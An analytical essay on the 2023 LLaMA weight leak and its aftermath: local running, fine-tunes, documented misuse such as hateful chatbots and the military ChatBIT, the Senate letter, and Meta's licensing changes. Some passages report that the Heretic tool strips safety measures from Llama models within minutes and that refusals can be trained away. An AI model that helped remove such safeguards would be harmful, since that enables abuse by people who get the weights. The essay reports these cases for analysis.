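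Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the Heretic project said it was "recanting", a joke on its name, and had removed every model derived from Llama from the repositories it controls. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* also reports that the notice came by email and that the project complied.

Neither account gives the legal grounds, so Meta may have relied on copyright, the licence or both. By then its licence was much better suited to removing copies than the one it had in 2023. The Llama 4 use policy, as copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibits users from intentionally removing safety measures. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an analysis of the Llama 3 terms, notes that Meta can end the licence for any breach and require immediate deletion of the model. The original LLaMA licence had no deletion clause.

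Heretic's maintainer was also easier to pressure than llamanon. The maintainer was publicly known, had accounts to keep, and removed the Llama models without a public dispute. But the removals covered only Heretic's own repositories, and other people had published altered models too. The program stayed available, and the Irish Times article says reporters used it to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

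The project then worked on becoming harder to shut down. In a post that does not mention Meta, the Heretic Project rated its access to models as poor because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, an American site. It already had a copy of its code on a German site, and it has since put its official releases on IPFS, a network in which users' computers supply the files, much as in a torrent. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, and the project has asked users to keep copies.

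## What people built with the weights, and what harm was documented

By 20 March 2023, when Meta's contractor sent GitHub its notice about Presser's repository, people were already running LLaMA on laptops and phones. Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training the smallest model to follow instructions.

### Running LLaMA on a laptop

A computer needs to hold all of a language model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The largest LLaMA took up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, and the larger version of Nvidia's A100 processor holds only 80 gigabytes.

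Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, that model's 65 billion weights need about 33 gigabytes, and the other models shrink in proportion:

| Model | Size at 16 bits per weight | Size at 4 bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 13 GB | 3 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 7 GB |
| 33B | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| 65B | 130 GB | 33 GB |

Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and 4 bits only 16, so quantization involves a lot of rounding. A program typically splits the weights into small groups and chooses a step size for each group. If the step is 0.1, it stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and later reads it back as 0.2. The model adds up thousands of weighted numbers at a time, so many of these errors cancel out. The step sizes also take up space, which is probably why real files were a little larger than in the table. *Large language models are having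 their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) gives 4 gigabytes for the 7B model and just under 8 for the 13B.

On 10 March, two weeks after Meta's announcement and about a week after the leak, a programmer in Sofia named Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA in this form. It used a computer's ordinary processor, so people didn't need a large graphics card. In his notes to *llama.cpp* (2023), he described it as "hacked in an evening" and said he had no idea if it worked correctly. He had tested only the 7B model.

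Simon Willison, a software developer, ran the 7B model that night and the 13B model the next morning on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory, according to his notes in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware. Other people then tried much smaller machines, which he listed in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). The last column below assumes that a 100-word answer takes about 133 tokens.

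| Date in March 2023 | Device | Reported speed | Time for 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–12 | Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory | 10 seconds per token | 22 minutes |
| 13 | Pixel 6 phone | 26 seconds per token | about an hour |
| 14 | Pixel 5 phone | 1 second per token | 2 minutes |

The first two results were too slow to be practical, since the model took an hour to write a paragraph. But a day later someone ran it 26 times as fast on an older phone. On 12 March a developer released Dalai, which let people set up and start LLaMA with two short commands.

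It was less clear how much quantization reduced the models' quality. Willison wrote on 13 March that he had not yet seen a robust comparison. Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop* quotes a press test in which the 4-bit 7B model ran at a reasonable speed on a MacBook Air but fell short of ChatGPT. The test doesn't show how much of that gap came from quantization, because the 7B model was also the weakest of the four and Meta had not trained any of them to chat.

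Gerganov's program lasted much longer than LLaMA. His company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and Willison wrote at the time that Gerganov's influence on locally run models was hard to overstate.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Because LLaMA was a base model, someone who wanted a poem about pandas had to type something like the poem's title and hope the model would continue with the poem. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers fixes this, but the examples are expensive if people have to write them.

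Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used another model to write the training examples for LLaMA 7B. The Stanford researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more like them, including a few as samples in each request. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7B model on them took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

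Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Chance alone could shift either count by a dozen, so the test shows only that the judges had no strong preference. The judges may also have rewarded good writing over accuracy. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. In one example, it named the wrong city as Tanzania's capital.

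On 30 March, academics from Berkeley and four other universities announced Vicuna, a 13B model (LMSYS, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to the website ShareGPT. Training took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

LMSYS's headline claim was that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 had graded answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. The percentage is also less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 graded generously. In another comparison, it gave the unmodified LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, 513 points out of 800, about three quarters of ChatGPT's score.

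Both models were still far more usable than what Meta had sent out, and they took little extra computation to make. LMSYS puts the original training of LLaMA-7B at 82,000 processor-hours, whereas Stanford's fine-tuning took 24. Almost all the expense was in training the original weights, so anyone who had them could afford the fine-tuning.

### Approved copies and leaked copies

Alpaca did not depend on the leak, because Meta had approved Stanford's access. LMSYS did not say in its announcement how it got LLaMA, but its members were university researchers of the kind Meta had invited to apply.

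Both groups also tried to keep to Meta's licence when they shared their results. Stanford published its data and recipe immediately, but held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance. It later released what it calls a weight diff, a file containing only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.80 in LLaMA and 0.83 in Alpaca, the file holds 0.03. Someone with LLaMA's weights can add the differences to them to get Alpaca, but the differences are useless alone. LMSYS released the first version of Vicuna in the same way, "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

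This was careful, and perhaps more than the licence required, since it allowed recipients to distribute derivative works for non-commercial research. But a program that adds two files together can't check whether the user got Meta's file from Meta. At least one later project told its users they could find the original weights on the internet. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

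The leak mattered to llama.cpp mostly because it gave users the weights. The program contains no weights, and Gerganov could have written it with an approved copy. But running LLaMA on a home laptop appealed mainly to hobbyists, whom Meta's criteria excluded, so many of them must have used the torrent or Presser's mirror. Willison described the torrent in his post of 11 March but didn't say where he got his own copy.

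### What people feared in March 2023

Within days of the leak, The Verge reported a split between people who expected harm and people who thought wider access would make AI safer. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned of a lot of spam and phishing. Willison, who was delighted to have LLaMA on his laptop, gave a similar list a few days later: spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, fake news and automated radicalisation.

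Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a flood of disinformation would follow, because false text was already very cheap to produce and the difficult part was getting people to see and believe it. This argument is good for fake news, where one well-made story can serve a million readers, but weaker for phishing and romance scams, where a criminal can reach the victim directly and a message written for that person may work better than a standard one. Even for these scams, a fraudster in 2023 could have used a hosted chatbot to write many of the messages, since a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks harmless.

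### BasedGPT and other hateful chatbots

The misuse documented in the first few months was largely hateful text. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* describes BasedGPT, a bot that Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer and 4chan user, set up on the chat service Discord in March 2023. "Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects. The bot explained when one might use a racial slur and ranked ethnicities from worst to best on request. When Vice asked it who won the Second World War, its answer began with the number 40,579,371.

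Ortega conceded that users couldn't hold a conversation with the bot, and said they had to phrase their prompts carefully. His Discord server had a little over 350 members, some of whom had joined because the model was uncensored. The direct harm was probably small, but the bot showed how little effort it took to get offensive output from LLaMA's weights.

Vice reported that Ortega had built BasedGPT on the leaked weights, but *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega said his copy was a legitimate download. The evidence in the Vice article doesn't settle this. Presser looked at a screenshot and thought the bot was probably running LLaMA, but an approved copy and a leaked one would look identical. "Legitimate" is also ambiguous. Ortega may have meant that Meta approved him, or only that his files came from Meta's server, as they would have if he had used the link Presser publicised.

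If Meta did approve him, the best-known early misuse of LLaMA was by someone on the access list. Meta told Vice that it investigated suspected violations of the research licence, but did not say whether it was investigating this one.

Later that month, Vice covered another project on Ortega's server. Members pasted in conversations from the dating app Tinder and sent back replies written by a language model, to find the smallest model that could arrange a date. Nobody was asking for money, but a romance scammer would use much the same method.

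Ortega was not alone. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, reported in June that customised chatbots and screenshots of their conversations were still flooding 4chan. Some users had adapted LLaMA, but others had used publicly available AI tools, so only some of this material could have come from the leak.

Fraud is much harder to connect to a particular model. People who made a hateful chatbot posted the results and boasted about them, but scammers have good reason to keep quiet, and nothing in a phishing email shows which model wrote it. Ladish's prediction could therefore have been largely right even if there is little evidence that LLaMA was involved.

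### ChatBIT

The most serious documented use became public in November 2024. A Reuters investigation, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), reported that six researchers in China had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, published its own analysis the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024).

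ChatBIT was meant to help with open-source intelligence, the analysis of material that anyone can obtain, such as news reports. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, explain that existing models invented too much to be useful for this. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. They then tested the result against Vicuna-13B on military questions:

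| Measure | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.59 |

BLEU and ROUGE count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If these scores are on the usual scale of 0 to 100, ChatBIT's leads are modest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information, but word overlap is poor evidence of that, since an answer with one wrong date can share nearly every word with the correct one. ChatBIT was trained on military dialogue and Vicuna was a general chatbot, so some lead was to be expected. Cheung describes two questions on which ChatBIT did clearly better, one of them about the US Army Research Laboratory, but the developers chose these examples.

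Some of the coverage made ChatBIT sound stronger than this. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's "ChatGPT-4", and Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. The figure seems to come from LMSYS's informal test, in which GPT-4 judged Vicuna against the weaker ChatGPT of March 2023.

Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT's developers started from a model that already had that training, and Stanford needed only 52,000 examples for Alpaca. But fine-tuning on this scale mostly changes how a model answers and adds limited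 knowledge, so her doubts about ChatBIT's abilities were reasonable.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The original LLaMA licence had also prohibited military use. Meta also told Reuters (2024) that the role of a "single, and outdated" model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Fortune (2024) also doubted that ChatBIT mattered much, and noted that Meta had just begun letting US military contractors use Llama for similar purposes.

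The sources disagree about which model the researchers used, but it was almost certainly the original LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and the English abstract. Pomfret and Pang name "Llama 2 13B" and say that Meta released it in February 2023, which cannot be right, because Llama 2 came out that July. OODA Loop's version of the same story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung also mentions Llama 2, but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens and cites Meta's February 2023 paper, both of which fit the original LLaMA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, from the Singapore institute RSIS, still named Llama 2 in summer 2025.

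None of this shows that they used a leaked copy. Zhang and colleagues don't say in the abstract where their weights came from, and neither Reuters nor Cheung identifies the source. The weights could have come from the torrent or one of the many re-uploads. But Meta had accepted applications from academic researchers worldwide, and three of the six authors were at the Beijing Institute of Technology. One of them, or a colleague, could have applied and received the files by email. In that case, it was the military use that breached the licence, and preventing the leak would have made no difference.

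### How much the leak itself changed

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a stronger model, to anyone who accepted its licence. The leak therefore gave people outside the access list a head start of about four and a half months. They would have had a better model by the end of July anyway, unless the leak was part of the reason Meta released Llama 2. Projects switched to Llama 2 quickly, and LMSYS rebuilt Vicuna on it in August.

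The military work fits this pattern. Cheung describes a simulation by the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, in which a system using Llama 2 improved the scores for radar-jamming strategies by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO studied Llama 2 for simulated battles. Neither group needed the leak, because Llama 2 could be downloaded without it. ChatBIT's developers published in 2024, when they too could have downloaded Llama 2, so the leak was at most a convenience for them. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have used both open-source and proprietary models, some of them foreign, for intelligence tools.

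The leak probably mattered more for the hateful chatbots of spring 2023, since no Llama model was openly available then. Even so, anyone determined to generate offensive text could already download older open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. Willison thought that LLaMA, unlike the earlier open models, offered GPT-3's abilities on hardware he owned.

The sudden growth of hobbyist work around llama.cpp is the effect easiest to attribute to the leak. Without the torrent and the mirror, Gerganov's program would have had few users outside universities until July. Much of what those users did was harmless, and some of it was also useful to researchers and companies. In March, Presser told Vice that he expected LLaMA to be mostly beneficial, but that the leak would lead to fewer model releases in the long term. Meta instead made its next model, Llama 2, more widely available that July.

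## The Senate's questions and Meta's change to an open licence

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what the company had done to prevent the leak. They wrote on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), which they led. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence.

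### The letter of 6 June 2023

The senators accepted that outsiders with the full model can find weaknesses for others to fix, and can do research that closed systems such as GPT-4 don't readily allow. They also worried that keeping AI inside a few companies would entrench the largest technology firms. But they thought that, for now, a company could respond to abuse much better if it kept control of its model, because weights stay available to criminals permanently once they are public.

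They also wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given the "seemingly minimal" protections, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk.

The complaint about protections is well supported. Meta had emailed recipients a link that worked for anyone who had it, and its licence set no rules for storing the files. At least one outsider had predicted the leak. At the end of February, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offered a $100 bet that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months. When he published the offer in his newsletter, *Import AI 319* (2023), on 6 March, he added that this had already happened.

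The complaint about risk assessment is weaker. The senators based it on finding little about preventing abuse in Meta's paper and model card, but a company can discuss a risk without publishing the discussion. The New York Times (2023) reported in December that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted an open release of the model before it came out, partly because people with bad intentions might use it and Meta would be blamed. Meta's executives therefore did argue about misuse, but it is still unknown whether anyone there estimated how likely an approved researcher was to leak the files.

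The letter contains little evidence of harm from the leak. The senators wrote that LLaMA would write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. Most fraudsters can write such a note themselves. The senators also cited the Tinder experiment and a public demo of Alpaca, which Stanford took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford had Meta's approval to use LLaMA, so the demo would have had the same problems without a leak.

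### Nine questions and no published reply

The senators asked nine numbered questions and gave Meta until 15 June to answer. Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told a staff meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research".

Partial answers to several of the questions are public:

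| What the senators asked | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- |
| How many researchers did Meta approve? | 4,000, according to The New York Times |
| How did Meta choose them? | Case by case, from broad categories of researcher |
| What safeguards did it use against a leak? | A signed download link and a licence |
| Whom did it consult? | At least its legal and policy teams, some of whom objected |
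| What did it do after the leak? | It sent takedown notices |
| Had it considered an API or a sandbox? | No public answer |

The only available figure for the size of the access list is 4,000. The New York Times report doesn't date it, so it may cover only the first round of approvals. If Meta approved nobody else, it granted only about one in 25 of the more than 100,000 requests it eventually received. That would suggest a stricter process than the one Clark described, in which Meta gave the weights to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", though most of the other applicants could have been waiting for an answer.

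The last question in the table is the most relevant to whether Meta could have avoided the leak. Meta had argued that hosted access, which is usually provided through an API, was too limited for research. In a sandbox, researchers could have examined the model's internals and retrained it on Meta's machines without downloading the weights. This would have allowed much of the research Meta wanted, but Meta would have had to supply the computing. One processor for each of 4,000 researchers comes to about twice the number Meta used to train the largest LLaMA. The researchers wouldn't all have needed one at the same time, so a company of Meta's size could probably have afforded it. Meta would also have had to stop researchers from copying the weights out. That is a hard security problem, but there would have been far fewer places to guard than 4,000 researchers' own computers.

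### How people interpreted the leak

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that models should be open enough for outsiders to understand the risks, but not so open that people can easily exploit them. He gave Meta some credit for seeking that balance. After the leak, malicious actors could get LLaMA anyway, so the application form mainly restricted people who followed the rules. Meserole's reasoning can support either tighter control of the next model or a fully public release, and Meta chose the public release.

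Clark was more interested in Meta's incentives. He thought Meta was using open access to stand out from competitors that offered only hosted models, and that this shortened the time between a laboratory developing a new ability and everybody having it. He called this a "race to the bottom", from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion, and expected a fully open model to follow. He did not claim this was necessarily bad, and he expected people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA. Clark's own company competed with Meta and kept its weights private, so he had an interest in the question. His prediction held up well. By June, a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had released the weights of Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model, and Llama 2 followed in July.

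Stella Biderman of EleutherAI warned that the leak would make future releases harder and damage trust between companies and the academics they share research with, according to The Verge. In May 2023, after somebody gave CNBC details of how Google had trained its PaLM 2 model, Google researcher Lucas Beyer similarly wrote that such leaks lead to less openness over time, in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Biderman's prediction about releases was wrong for Meta, which made its next model easier to get. But she may have been right about trust, since the terms of Llama 2 no longer depended on academics keeping the files to themselves.

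Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, was more worried by the senators' letter than by the leak. He described it to VentureBeat as part of a "politics of intimidation", in which lawmakers discourage open models without passing a law. He expected them to pressure the websites and companies that host such models next. He has a point, since the senators reminded Meta that it was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission, and that Congress was considering legislation. But it is normal for a Senate subcommittee to ask questions when a company loses control of a product, and the two senators had acknowledged the benefits of openness. If they meant to intimidate Meta, they failed, as a week later VentureBeat was relaying a report that Meta planned to make the next version commercially available.

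Other critics of the letter doubted that LLaMA was dangerous enough to justify it. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, pointed out that the largest LLaMA was only about three times the size of an open model that EleutherAI had already released, and much smaller than the best closed models. He preferred to regulate how people use the technology rather than who can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together had rebuilt LLaMA's training dataset for public use, said spammers had much cheaper ways to write spam. Both arguments depend on the model being fairly weak, so they give little guidance about a much more capable one.

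Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, defended the original restriction in an April 2023 interview with VentureBeat, by which time anyone could download LLaMA from the torrent or the mirror. She said the right level of access depends on how much harm a model could do. "Many people would have been very happy to go totally open," she said, but she didn't think that was responsible "today". Yann LeCun had blamed the restriction on the reaction to Galactica. The two explanations are compatible, since The New York Times reported that Meta's lawyers worried about both misuse and who would be blamed for it.

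### Llama 2's licence and its expiring links

With Llama 2, Meta mostly stopped choosing recipients and instead asked them to accept a licence. Meta offered the models to individuals, researchers and "businesses of all sizes", according to the instructions in its *Llama 2* code repository. Applicants filled in a form on Meta's website, accepted the licence and received a signed link by email. They could then also request access on Hugging Face, which took a day or two.

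| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could get it | Researchers Meta selected | Nearly anyone who accepted the licence |
| Commercial use | No | Yes, under Meta's terms |
| Passing on copies | Unclear | Yes, under Meta's terms |
| Life of a download link | The leaked one worked for at least 27 hours after the torrent appeared | 24 hours, with a limit on downloads |

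Meta still said that requests needed approval, so there was some kind of check. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast recorded on the day of the release, Simon Willison called this "kind of stupid". He had already downloaded a copy from someone else that afternoon, and the licence allowed people to redistribute the model. Meta probably wanted the form as a record of who had accepted its terms, since it can't have expected the form to keep the files from spreading. Such a record is useful against a company that breaks the terms, particularly while it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights.

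The expiring links would have stopped one part of the 2023 leak. Meta must have issued the leaker's link before the torrent existed, so with a 24-hour limit it would have expired within a day of the first post. Shawn Presser would probably have found that the link no longer worked, but that would have delayed his mirror by less than a day.

But an expired link only prevents new downloads from Meta's server, so people can still run copies they already have. A limit on downloads has the same weakness, because llamanon needed to download the files only once. Both limits mostly protect Meta's server from strangers who find an old link.

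Meta put more of its safety work into the model itself. It trained Llama 2's chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but they sometimes refused harmless ones too. One host of the podcast had seen a version decline to explain how to kill a process, the ordinary term for stopping a computer program. Meta also held back a 34-billion-weight version because, he said, it had not had time to red-team it, which means having people try to provoke harmful answers. Holding back a model is a much firmer control than a form because it keeps the model from everyone outside the company. Refusals are a much weaker control, since anyone with the weights can train them away.

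In October, The Verge (2023) reported that researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands considered it misleading for Meta to call the result open source. Pineau acknowledged the limits and defended them as a balance between sharing information and the possible cost to Meta's business. Meta had also become more secretive about training data. The first LLaMA paper described its data in enough detail for Together to reconstruct the dataset, but the speakers on Latent Space noted that the Llama 2 paper did not. They suspected that lawsuits over copyrighted books were part of the reason.

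### Did the leak cause the change?

Meta opened Llama 2 after the leak, but that order doesn't prove that it did so because the leak had shown that restricting LLaMA was pointless. The leak did show Meta what a large public could do with its models. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released in the same week as the senators' letter, Zuckerberg said it had been "really neat to see" people run LLaMA on their own devices. He also said that llama.cpp had made the model more efficient, so that Meta itself could now run it with much less computing. Much of this work came from hobbyists who could not have got the weights under Meta's rules.

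However, Meta's researchers had wanted an open release even before the leak. According to The New York Times, LeCun had long argued that publishing models would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up with its rivals. Around the start of 2023, Zuckerberg told him he was probably right. LeCun's colleagues in Paris then asked to release the model that became LLaMA as open source, but the legal and policy teams resisted. The newspaper doesn't say who proposed the access list, but the list looks like a compromise between the researchers and those teams.

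Zuckerberg's own account is consistent with this. He told Fridman that Meta had put off questions about a commercial release with the first version, and that for the second the question was "how to do it". He expected an open release to bring outside innovation that would improve Meta's products, along with feedback on safety, and both reasons would have applied without a leak.

When Fridman asked what Meta had learned from the leak about releasing the next version safely, Zuckerberg talked about lessons from other people's fine-tuning and didn't mention vetting, links or storage. He conceded that LLaMA "did leave the building" because Meta had shared it with so many researchers. But he seemed fairly satisfied with the licence, because no reputable company was trying to put the model into a commercial product. The senators were worried about criminals, who don't care about licences, while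 Zuckerberg was talking about businesses, which generally do. If his main test was whether businesses complied, the licence had worked even after the access list failed, so it made sense to keep a licence and drop the list.

People who got the files through the leak also had no permission to build businesses on them. In March 2023, Willison predicted in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* that LLaMA would probably remain a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms. Meta could therefore still gain from a new licence, and it had a reason to act before developers settled on someone else's open model.

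The leak probably made the decision easier by showing how much outsiders would contribute, and perhaps by weakening the case for restricting access. It doesn't seem to have been the original reason. Zuckerberg would probably not have wanted to credit a leak for a change of strategy, so his account isn't conclusive, but The New York Times' sources describe the same disagreement from before the release. Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, had warned Zuckerberg that open releases could attract regulators' attention. The senators' letter was that kind of attention, and Meta went ahead with Llama 2 anyway.

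### Meta's policy since Llama 2

Meta never promised to publish every model. Pineau told MIT Technology Review (2023) that openness was right for the moment but that she didn't know if it would still be the strategy in five years. Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta would have to think much harder about releasing anything close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and had not decided what it would do.

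Zuckerberg was more confident in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In an accompanying essay, he rejected the idea that closed models would keep AI from China, arguing that capable states are good at espionage and that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy. He is probably right that a determined intelligence service could steal weights from many companies. But LLaMA reached 4chan through an approved recipient's link, and nothing suggests that a state was involved. Security that can't stop a foreign intelligence service may still stop a careless researcher or an ordinary criminal, whereas an open release gives the weights to all of them.

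The US government took a similar position to Meta's a week later, for different reasons. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the open weights of systems then available. According to *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the agency looked at marginal risk, which is the extra risk that comes from publishing the weights, rather than the risks of AI in general.

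The senators' example of a note from someone pretending to be a son shows how such a test works. LLaMA will write the note, but people could also write it themselves or use another program, so the test must measure how much more fraud they commit because they can get LLaMA's weights. The extra risk is close to zero for that note, but it could be large for a model that helped with something few people can do alone.

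Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as admitting that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models and that measuring marginal risk was extremely difficult. The agency's advice was about the systems of mid-2024, which are far weaker than those of October 2026, so it can't settle whether to publish the weights of a leading model now.

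Meta has since moved away from routinely publishing its best models. Pineau, whom Fortune (2025) described as the face of the company's open-source approach, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. A year later Meta followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark, a closed model. Less than three years earlier, Pineau had rightly doubted that the open strategy would last five years. Meta still released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to such releases, according to the Hindustan Times. Meta now seems to decide model by model whether to release the weights, and it did not go back to sending copies to a list of approved researchers for either Muse model.

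## Other restricted weight releases that leaked or held

Developers had given model weights to limited groups before LLaMA. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, Meta with a larger model than LLaMA in May 2022, and the start-up Stability AI with an image generator in August 2022. The practice continued after the LLaMA leak. The table compares LLaMA with six other models that a limited group had before the public did.

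| Model | Recipients | What they received | Time to leak | Route | Source traced? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Research partners | Versions not yet public | No known leak | | | OpenAI published the full model that year |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | 668 entities by 26 July 2022 | Full weights | None known by March 2023 | | | Meta offered LLaMA to the same groups |
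| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | About 1,000 researchers | Version 1.3 | About a week | 4chan | Not publicly | Public release about five days later |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Up to 4,000 researchers | All four models | About a week | 4chan, torrent | To one recipient's link, but no public name | Takedown notices, then an open licence for Llama 2 |
| SDXL 0.9, June 2023 | Academics, testers and creators | Two-part image model | About four weeks at most | Torrent sites | Not publicly | Takedowns, then public release |
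| "miqu", January 2024 | A few customers of Mistral | Quantized, watermarked copy | Four months at most | Hugging Face, 4chan | To a customer's employee | Mistral asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently one day before release | Hugging Face, 4chan | Not publicly | Public release the next day |

### GPT-2 and OPT-175B

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion came later that year. OpenAI called this a staged release in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It also let research partners work with versions it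 had not yet published.

None of OpenAI's partners is publicly known to have leaked GPT-2. The partners were few, had a working relationship with OpenAI, and had to keep the files to themselves for less than a year. File size can't explain the lack of a known leak, because the largest GPT-2 model takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and would fit on a memory stick.

OPT-175B is a better comparison because Meta released it in much the same way as LLaMA. It is a language model with 175 billion weights, as many as GPT-3. In its paper *OPT* (2022), Meta offered the model to the same groups it invited to apply for LLaMA nine months later, from academics to industrial research laboratories. Meta also chose a non-commercial licence, partly to prevent misuse.

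More than 4,500 individuals and institutions asked for OPT-175B in less than three months. By 26 July 2022 Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address matching their institution, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link.

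Meta may have used the same checks for LLaMA, but it did not publicly describe any this detailed. None of these checks concerned how a recipient would store the files. Even so, no leak of OPT-175B seems to have been publicly known ten months after its announcement, when Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak.

Careful screening may have helped, but people also had much less reason to leak OPT-175B. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, so holding it in memory took five of the larger A100 processors. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would have needed about 88 gigabytes, too much for the laptop on which Willison ran LLaMA. Meta had also published all the smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion weights, for anyone to download, so a hobbyist would have gained little from the restricted one.

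### Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text descriptions. Its developers released the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022, and Hugging Face hosted the files for those with access, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The music technology site CDM reported that applicants had to submit academic credentials. 80 Level, a site for game artists, wrote that the team had restricted the weights to prevent misuse and harm. ActuIA, a French magazine about AI, put the number of researchers at about 1,000.

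The model leaked before its public release on 22 August, and 4chan users used it to generate nude images of celebrities. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates this use to 17 August. If the weights also leaked around then, they stayed within the access list for about a week, as LLaMA's did. The entry is based on a single TechCrunch article, so the date could be off by a few days.

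More than 10,000 other people had been testing Stable Diffusion through hosted access, making 1.7 million images a day. They could also misuse the model, but they couldn't leak its weights because they never received them.

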